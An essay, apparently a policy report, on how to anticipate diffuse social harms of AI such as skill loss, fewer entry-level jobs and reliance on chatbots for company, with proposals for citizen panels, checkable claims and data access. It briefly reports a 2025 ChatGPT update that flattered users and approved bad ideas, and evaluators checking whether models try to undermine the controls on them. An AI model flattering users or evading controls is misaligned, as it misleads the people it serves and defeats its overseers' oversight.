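In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can weaken operators' skills. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, and reasoned from what psychologists already knew about practice and memory. An operator who only watches a machine gets out of practice, but still has to take over when it fails, which is when the work is hardest.

In the 2016 British dialogue, one of the public's main fears was being replaced. DataEthics's summary of the results includes over-reliance on machines as part of that fear. This is close to a warning about loss of skill, but it does not specify whose skill or which tasks. Some of the people who wrote stories about chatbots for Kieslich and colleagues feared a loss of critical thinking, as did the young Canadians in 2025. Citizens named the effect well after Bainbridge did and added little detail to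 her account.

The best evidence from medicine concerns the Polish doctors mentioned earlier. Before AI arrived, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the colonoscopies studied. After they had become used to AI, they found one in 22.4% of those done without it. But the study was not randomized, and the clinics also became busier, so tiredness may explain part of the fall.

Trials in education compare groups more fairly. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania ran one with nearly 1,000 secondary pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower than them in a later exam where no one had AI. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints and held back the answers, did about as well in the exam as pupils who had never had AI.

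Anthropic found something similar in a trial published in January 2026. Programmers who learned an unfamiliar tool with AI help averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who learned it without AI. The trial had only 52 participants. Those who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

Other results point the opposite way. In Nigeria, pupils who attended after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher learned considerably more English than pupils who did not. The sessions also gave them extra hours of study, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the chatbot.

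These trials suggest that the harm depends on whether people use AI to avoid the work or to understand it. They do not show how often people do each in ordinary life, and the longest lasted only weeks. People also disagree about whether losing a skill matters. Few adults miss long division, because a calculator is always at hand, but a doctor whose AI fails during an examination still needs to be able to spot a growth.

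### Fewer first jobs

For two centuries, people have warned that machines will take jobs. The most influential recent warning came in 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They put 47% of American jobs at high risk, possibly within a decade or two, and found that the risk was lower in jobs that paid more and required more education. A computing degree might therefore have seemed a safe choice.

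Citizens also raised jobs. Ipsos MORI phrased the fear it heard in 2016 as "This technology could replace me." Work was also a separate topic in the citizens' workshops behind the Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018). But someone who never gets a first job has not been replaced, so a general fear of replacement would not have led anyone to track how many beginners companies hire.

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a prominent warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He offered this as his personal judgement. If the best American data is right, the number of these jobs had already begun to fall.

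Economists at Stanford University reported in August 2025 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The data came from ADP, a company that handles wages for millions of American workers.

Economists who linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records found no measurable effect on average pay or hours through 2024. Their study mainly followed people who already had jobs, so it may have missed a fall in hiring. Yale University's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than during earlier waves of technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

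The main dispute is over the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both would hurt young programmers just as chatbots appeared. The Stanford economists allowed for shocks that affect a whole company, but a company short of money may cut beginners first whether or not it uses AI. The managers Anthropic interviewed in 2026 did describe hiring less because of AI, but they were Anthropic's customers.

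### Naming the effect, judging its size and acting

Reviewers cannot calculate a hit rate from three well-known effects, because the selection leaves out effects that nobody named beforehand and warnings about effects that did not occur. These cases can still show at what stage a warning failed.

A single specialist had described each of two harms, emotional reliance and loss of skill, decades ahead, so naming them was not the main difficulty. The warnings included no dates or estimates of scale. Weizenbaum's applied equally to 1980 and 2025, and a government that had started measuring reliance on chatbots in 1976 would have waited more than forty years for anything to count. Citizens did not supply these details either.

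The warning of job loss was right in general, but it was about the wrong people and missed the loss of first jobs. With a specific entry such as "companies will stop hiring graduates to write simple code", universities and governments would have known what to measure.

Whether anyone acted depended largely on how visible the harm was. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors. Airlines and regulators are held responsible for crashes, so they had a strong reason to respond. After parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, Character.AI restricted its service for users under 18 in October 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the same month. Allmendinger and colleagues describe similar changes at Snap and Meta after pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

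Richards and colleagues found that a response was no more likely when there was a known company to blame. Deepfakes by unknown people led to some of the strongest demands for new laws, probably because the victims and the damage were easy to see. Both are hard to see when hiring falls, because each applicant receives only an ordinary rejection.

Editors overwhelmed by submissions and users who lost a companion brought to light the two harms missing from expert lists. Neither group had been chosen to represent the public. Like the hunters who spoke to Berger's inquiry, they learned of the change through their daily activities, after it had begun. They noticed the harms early but did not predict them. An assessor could have learned of both harms by asking the right people a few weeks after they appeared.

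## What a credible assessment of diffuse AI harms would need

One improvement on past practice would be to ask people already living with a change, as the magazine editors and users of AI companions were. The table lists this and six other improvements, and the weakness each is meant to correct.

| Weakness | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Most concerns from the 2008 forum would fit any technology, and nobody could grade most early forecasts of the internet | Specific claims, each with a date and an indicator |
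| Forecasters kept underestimating AI, and most panels produced only one report | Repeated rounds |
| Editors and companion users met harms that were missing from experts' lists | Participants chosen for exposure as well as representativeness |
| The 2008 briefing already contained many of the concerns that panelists later raised | Briefings that do not dictate the answers |
| Incident databases hold few slow or diffuse harms | Usage data from AI companies and long-running surveys |
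| Economists still dispute whether AI caused the fall in hiring of beginners | Comparison groups |
| No official had to act on the reports of the 1997 and 2008 panels | A body obliged to respond |

### Claims that could turn out wrong

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify. She is writing about losing control of AI, and she worries that people are discussing audits before there is anything definite to audit. Assessors of social effects also lack definite claims to audit.

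Summaries often leave out precise material that came up in discussion. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) describes two workshops at which 19 senior practitioners from governments, international bodies, companies and research institutes discussed the future of data. It presents the results as seven "signals", one of which is that data governance is fragmenting. Zable and Verhulst attached no probabilities to the signals because they wanted to diagnose changes already under way.

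One much more specific example discussed was a navigation app in Taiwan that counted down to when a red light would change. The official timings were on a protected government network, but the company had worked them out from the movements of cars. An assessor could turn that into a claim such as "By 2029, companies in at least five countries will publish details of protected infrastructure that they inferred from customers' data." An outsider could check that claim, and a government could decide now which details it most wants to protect.

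Forecasting tournaments already write questions this way. Doing so mostly takes staff time, since somebody has to find a measure for each claim and settle the wording before anyone knows the answer. The main objection is that exact wording can exclude the event that matters, as it did in the survey question about restricting AI releases. Assessors can reduce this problem by keeping the participant's original story beside the exact claim and letting independent judges decide later whether the story came true in substance. The judges will sometimes disagree, but their disagreement would be recorded.

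### Whom to ask, and how often

A random panel of fifteen people has about a one-in-four chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If that group is the first to feel an effect, the panel will probably not hear about it. Assessors therefore need to seek out exposed people, as Berger's inquiry did in northern Canada. For AI in hiring, they could recruit through job centres and university careers offices. For AI companions, they could approach users' forums, as well as parents and flatmates, who may notice a change that the user does not.

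Recruiting exposed people takes more work than writing to a random sample, and those recruited may have a stake in the answer. A translator who has lost clients may blame AI for a decline that began earlier. One way to address this is to have exposed people name effects and a representative panel decide which of them deserve public money. The exposed group should also be able to reserve a place on the agenda, since van Merkerk's participants gave genetic privacy no votes when they chose their own topics.

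Zable and Verhulst acknowledge a limitation of their workshops, which captured a fast-moving subject at one moment. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this by surveying its members every month, but citizens who have to meet and deliberate can't keep up that pace. A slower arrangement, like the one in the German-speaking region of Belgium, might suit them. Since 2019 the region has had a permanent citizens' council, chosen by lot, which picks subjects for larger citizens' assemblies. Council members serve for 18 months, and a third of them change every six months.

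A similar council on AI could review its open claims twice a year, update their probabilities and add new claims. Two meetings a year at the price of the 1997 Boston panel would cost $128,000, before adjusting for nearly thirty years of inflation. Regular members may start to think like insiders, so it is important to rotate them. They may also focus on whatever product came out that month. Keeping old claims open helps, because members have to report what has happened to last year's claims before they add new ones.

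### What participants read first

Zable and Verhulst began with open questions so that participants would not fix on a framework the organisers had chosen. Their participants were senior specialists with plenty to say, but members of the public who have read nothing on the subject may answer such questions by repeating the news.

Organisers can test whether participants' concerns come from the briefing material by having each person list possible effects before receiving any of it and again after reading it, which takes about an extra hour. With enough participants, they could also give half of them a briefing that mentions, for example, privacy but not loneliness, and the other half one that mentions loneliness but not privacy. If participants mostly raise the effects they have just read about, their concerns are poor evidence that they can anticipate effects on their own.

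Analysis after the workshops can also discard early signs. Zable and Verhulst kept developments that came up in both workshops and from several kinds of institution, and set aside those that reflected one institution's circumstances. This guards against individual participants' pet concerns, but it would also have excluded the first editor's complaint about AI-written stories. Assessors looking for early signs should keep a separate list of single reports and check a few of them by telephone.

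An assessment needs its own comparison group too. On the day the citizen panel seals its list of expected effects, experts and an AI model could each produce one as well. Years later, the panel would get credit for foresight only if it had listed effects that occurred and were missing from the other two lists. It might still deserve credit for judging better which effects were important.

### Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning

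In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) propose a way to collect concrete accounts from many people at once. They want companies and regulators to go beyond checklists and accept responsibility for effects nobody yet knows about.

An ordinary risk assessment starts from a product's purpose, but Kieslich and colleagues pointed out in their study of chatbot stories that a personal chatbot has no fixed purpose. The same program may draft a CV and comfort a widow. Standard risk formulas do not help much with this. *The Missing Variable* (2025) reviewed risk assessment methods for traditional and AI systems and found none that included social factors in the formula itself, alongside terms such as probability and severity.

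Kieslich and colleagues had already tried their approach on news and chatbots, and those studies show how it works in practice.

1. The organisers choose a technology, a setting and a date, such as generative AI in the news five years ahead.
2. They recruit people who meet the technology in different roles, such as readers, journalists and software workers.
3. After a short explanation, each person writes a story about somebody affected by the technology.
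4. Researchers label the effects in the stories and compare what the different groups named.
5. Other lay people suggest who should prevent each harm, and a further group rates the suggestions.
6. A company or regulator considers the results together with its usual assessment.

Someone writing a story has to decide who is hurt, where and how, while someone filling in a questionnaire can leave all three open. *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger) also values stories because they bring out the experience of affected groups and are easy for politicians and the public to follow.

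The *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* accepts that made-up stories can't predict anything and gives the aim as imagining possible outcomes that can guide present action. Naming possible effects doesn't require prediction, but a regulator deciding which of fifty effects to measure has to consider which are likely.

Another objection is that stories are too loose to replace systematic assessment. Kieslich and colleagues reply that their method is meant to complement existing ones. Because a few writers may share the same blind spots, the guidebook recommends including people with different perspectives, expertise and experience. This is sound advice, but online recruitment may not produce such a mix, since the news consumers in the 2023 study were mostly young graduates.

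The method is inexpensive. The 119 news stories came to roughly 36,000 words, which a researcher can read in a day, though labelling takes longer. But the money would be wasted if the writers used a chatbot, and machine-written stories are harder to recognise now than in 2023. To avoid this, organisers could ask people to tell their stories aloud, in person or by telephone. It would also help to add a seventh step, in which the writer and a researcher turn the story into a claim with a date attached.

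### What EU law requires

Two EU laws require companies to look for some of these effects. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their service once the European Commission has designated them. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. The risks include foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, children and people's mental well-being. The companies must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

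A stand-alone chatbot comes under these duties only if the Commission designates it. ChatGPT would be large enough for designation, since OpenAI reported in 2025 that its search feature alone had about 120 million monthly users in the EU.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it defines broadly enough to include foreseeable harm to society as a whole. The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the duty more detail. Companies that sign it must always examine the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks to society, but have far more discretion over which ones to pursue.

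The Act also requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a "high-risk" AI system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm might follow and what they would do about it. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, but an ordinary private employer who uses it does not have to do this assessment. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

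Neither law gives affected people a right to be heard in these assessments. The preamble to the Digital Services Act says companies should, where appropriate, involve representatives of users and of groups their services might affect. The preamble to the AI Act is weaker, saying only that organisations "could involve" such representatives. Judges use a preamble to interpret a law, but it creates no duty of its own. The code of practice suggests frequent dialogue with affected people as one possible way to monitor a model after release, so a company can comply without holding any.

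These laws also fit diffuse second-order harms badly because each company assesses its own service or model. If applicants use a dozen different writing assistants and employers stop trusting cover letters, each developer can truthfully report that its product made little difference. A public body would have to assess the combined effect, and neither law assigns this task to anyone in particular.

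### What outside assessors can see

Companies that sell AI hold much of the information about how people use it. In autumn 2026, two of them began to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given METR access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

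The announced work does not include society-wide effects. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the focus as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. Apollo Research, for example, will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Accenture's work at Anthropic is similar and includes tests of safeguards. METR's first report from inside Anthropic was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster AI research could change society enormously, but METR was not studying how people outside the company would respond.

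Anthropic's stated purpose of helping outsiders understand the risks of building its models is broad enough to allow more than the present arrangements do. Those arrangements also give some idea of the terms social scientists could expect.

Social scientists given access to AI companies would probably have to accept limits on what they can publish. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require redactions in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in them. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish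 it independently. However, Apollo may tell readers how such limits affect its conclusions, and social scientists should insist on the same right.

Assessors' access can also be narrow and short. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to speak to staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay by six people, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. These periods may be long enough to examine a model, but not to track changes in people's friendships or careers.

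Funding is a further difficulty because Anthropic pays Accenture, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators. Governments that take up the proposal could ask for access to usage data in return.

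To assess diffuse harms, assessors would need internal company messages less than data on how long people of different ages use chatbots, what they use them for, and how this changes over the years. Companies can produce such data without anyone reading private conversations. In 2025, Anthropic had an AI system sort conversations by subject and found that people sought emotional support, advice or company in 2.9% of them. But that figure does not show how many people were involved or how often the same people returned.

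The privacy objection is serious, because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and even aggregate figures can expose someone in a small group. The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from designated platforms to study systemic risks, under conditions that protect users and trade secrets. Extending this model to AI companies would take up their staff's time and probably lead to disputes over what counts as a trade secret.

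Even complete data from one chatbot company would not show whether users have accounts with other companies or how often they talk to friends and family. That information has to come from surveys of the general population. The American Time Use Survey, for instance, has asked people since 2003 how they spent the previous day and who was with them. Its records would help show whether any decline in time with friends began before chatbots became popular.

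### A checkable claim about chatbots and company

The prediction that "people will rely on chatbots for company" has already come true and does not mention any harm. The evidence on whether such reliance makes people lonelier is mixed, so a useful prediction has to specify a change that might not happen. The table gives one possible version for the United States, with numbers that are only illustrative.

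| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | By the end of 2029, adults aged 18 to 29 who talk to a chatbot for company on most days will spend less time with friends because of it |
| Indicator | Hours a week with friends in person, from diaries that the same 4,000 young adults keep twice a year from 2027 |
| Comparison | Young adults who do not use chatbots for company but had similar jobs, homes and levels of loneliness in 2027 |
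| Threshold | The users' hours fall by at least 36 minutes a week more than the comparison group's |
| Scoring date | 31 March 2030 |
| Agreed response | Within 90 days, the responsible agency commissions a trial of a design change or publishes its reasons for refusing |

Citizens, experts and an AI forecasting program could each record a probability before the first diaries come in.

The threshold depends on how much harm matters and how precisely the survey can measure it. Suppose the agency would worry about a loss of one hour a week. People's social lives vary a good deal, so suppose also that changes in weekly hours have a standard deviation of 8 hours. If 15% of the sample become regular users, there will be 600 users and 3,400 others. The standard error of the difference between them is then

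√(8²/600 + 8²/3,400) ≈ 0.35 hours.

If the agency set the threshold at one hour, the survey would miss a true loss of one hour about half the time because of random variation. With a threshold of 0.6 hours, it would detect that loss about 87% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time if chatbots had no effect. If only 6% of the sample became regular users, the standard error would rise to about 0.53 hours, and missed losses and false alarms would both become more common. The organisers would then need to recruit more regular users.

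An agency might watch 20 such indicators, each with a 5% risk of false alarm. If chatbots had no effect on any of them and the errors were independent, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The agreed response is therefore a trial rather than a ban. The trial might test a chatbot that ends long evening sessions, or one that suggests contacting a friend the user has mentioned.

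The comparison group is the weakest part of the design. People who start using chatbots may already be losing touch with their friends, and matching them on earlier loneliness removes only some of that difference. Companies could create a better comparison group by offering a new companion feature to a random half of interested adults six months before the rest. Software companies often test features this way, so the added cost would be modest, but assessors would need access to the results even when they embarrassed the company.

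Random assignment can understate the harm to friendships, because one person's chatbot use also affects her friends. If a user stops going out on Fridays, her friends lose an evening with her whether or not they use chatbots. Time with friends then falls in the comparison group too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Researchers could instead compare whole colleges or towns where a feature arrived at different times, but they would need far more participants and would have to find places that were otherwise alike.

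The survey should record loneliness as well as hours spent with friends, because someone with no friends nearby may gain a good deal from a chatbot without losing any time with friends. If hours fall but people feel no worse, the agency will have to decide whether the drop counts as harm. No indicator can settle that question, but a citizen panel could discuss it before the results arrive, when nobody yet knows which answer would suit them.

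### Someone who has to answer

The agreed response is useful only if a particular body has promised to make it. The Belgian arrangement helps here too, because the regional parliament has to discuss the citizens' recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. Elected politicians keep the final decision, which answers the objection that fifteen or fifty people chosen by lot have no mandate to govern.

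Such a duty takes up lawmakers' time, and officials can satisfy it with a polite letter. Evasion is harder when the body has agreed to a threshold and a deadline beforehand, because journalists can ask a simple question when the deadline arrives. Publishing the reasons for refusing a trial next to the figures that triggered it would also help.

Choosing which public body must respond may be harder than requiring it to respond. A labour ministry could answer for hiring, but few governments have an agency responsible for friendship. A health ministry might take on friendship because loneliness affects health, but it would then probably treat the matter as one of illness. NASA's forum showed that an agency commissioning an assessment tends to ask about its own work. Citizens should therefore choose the claims first, and the government should then have to name someone to answer for each.

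### Would the money be better spent on monitoring?

People have forecast social change poorly, so one could argue for funding measurement and quick correction instead of citizen panels. This fits the case Collingridge, Guston and Sarewitz made for small, reversible steps. Software suits this approach unusually well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and approve of bad ideas. Users complained at once, and the company began to withdraw it within days, faster than any citizen panel could have worked.

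OpenAI said afterwards that its pre-release checks had included no specific test for flattery, although some testers had felt that the model was slightly off. Monitoring failed at that stage because nobody had planned to measure the effect. Users then caught the problem because they could see the flattery in every reply, but they could not have seen a gradual change in how employers hire.

Correcting a problem quickly also gets harder once people have adapted to the technology. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, removing the model harmed users who had grown attached to it, and the company had to weigh that harm against any benefit of the removal.

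Still, most of the money should probably go to monitoring, because it costs far more than panel meetings. If each diary cost $50 to collect, the survey of 4,000 young adults would cost $400,000 a year for a single effect. Measuring ten effects separately would cost $4 million a year, compared with $128,000 for two panel meetings at 1997 prices. Adding questions to existing surveys would be much cheaper, but space in them is limited too.

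At those prices, the panel would account for about 3% of the total and would help decide how to spend the rest. For effects that users can see within days, such as flattery, an agency could reasonably skip the panel and rely on complaints. For effects on hiring and friendship, it needs the panel's list first so the surveys can start in time.
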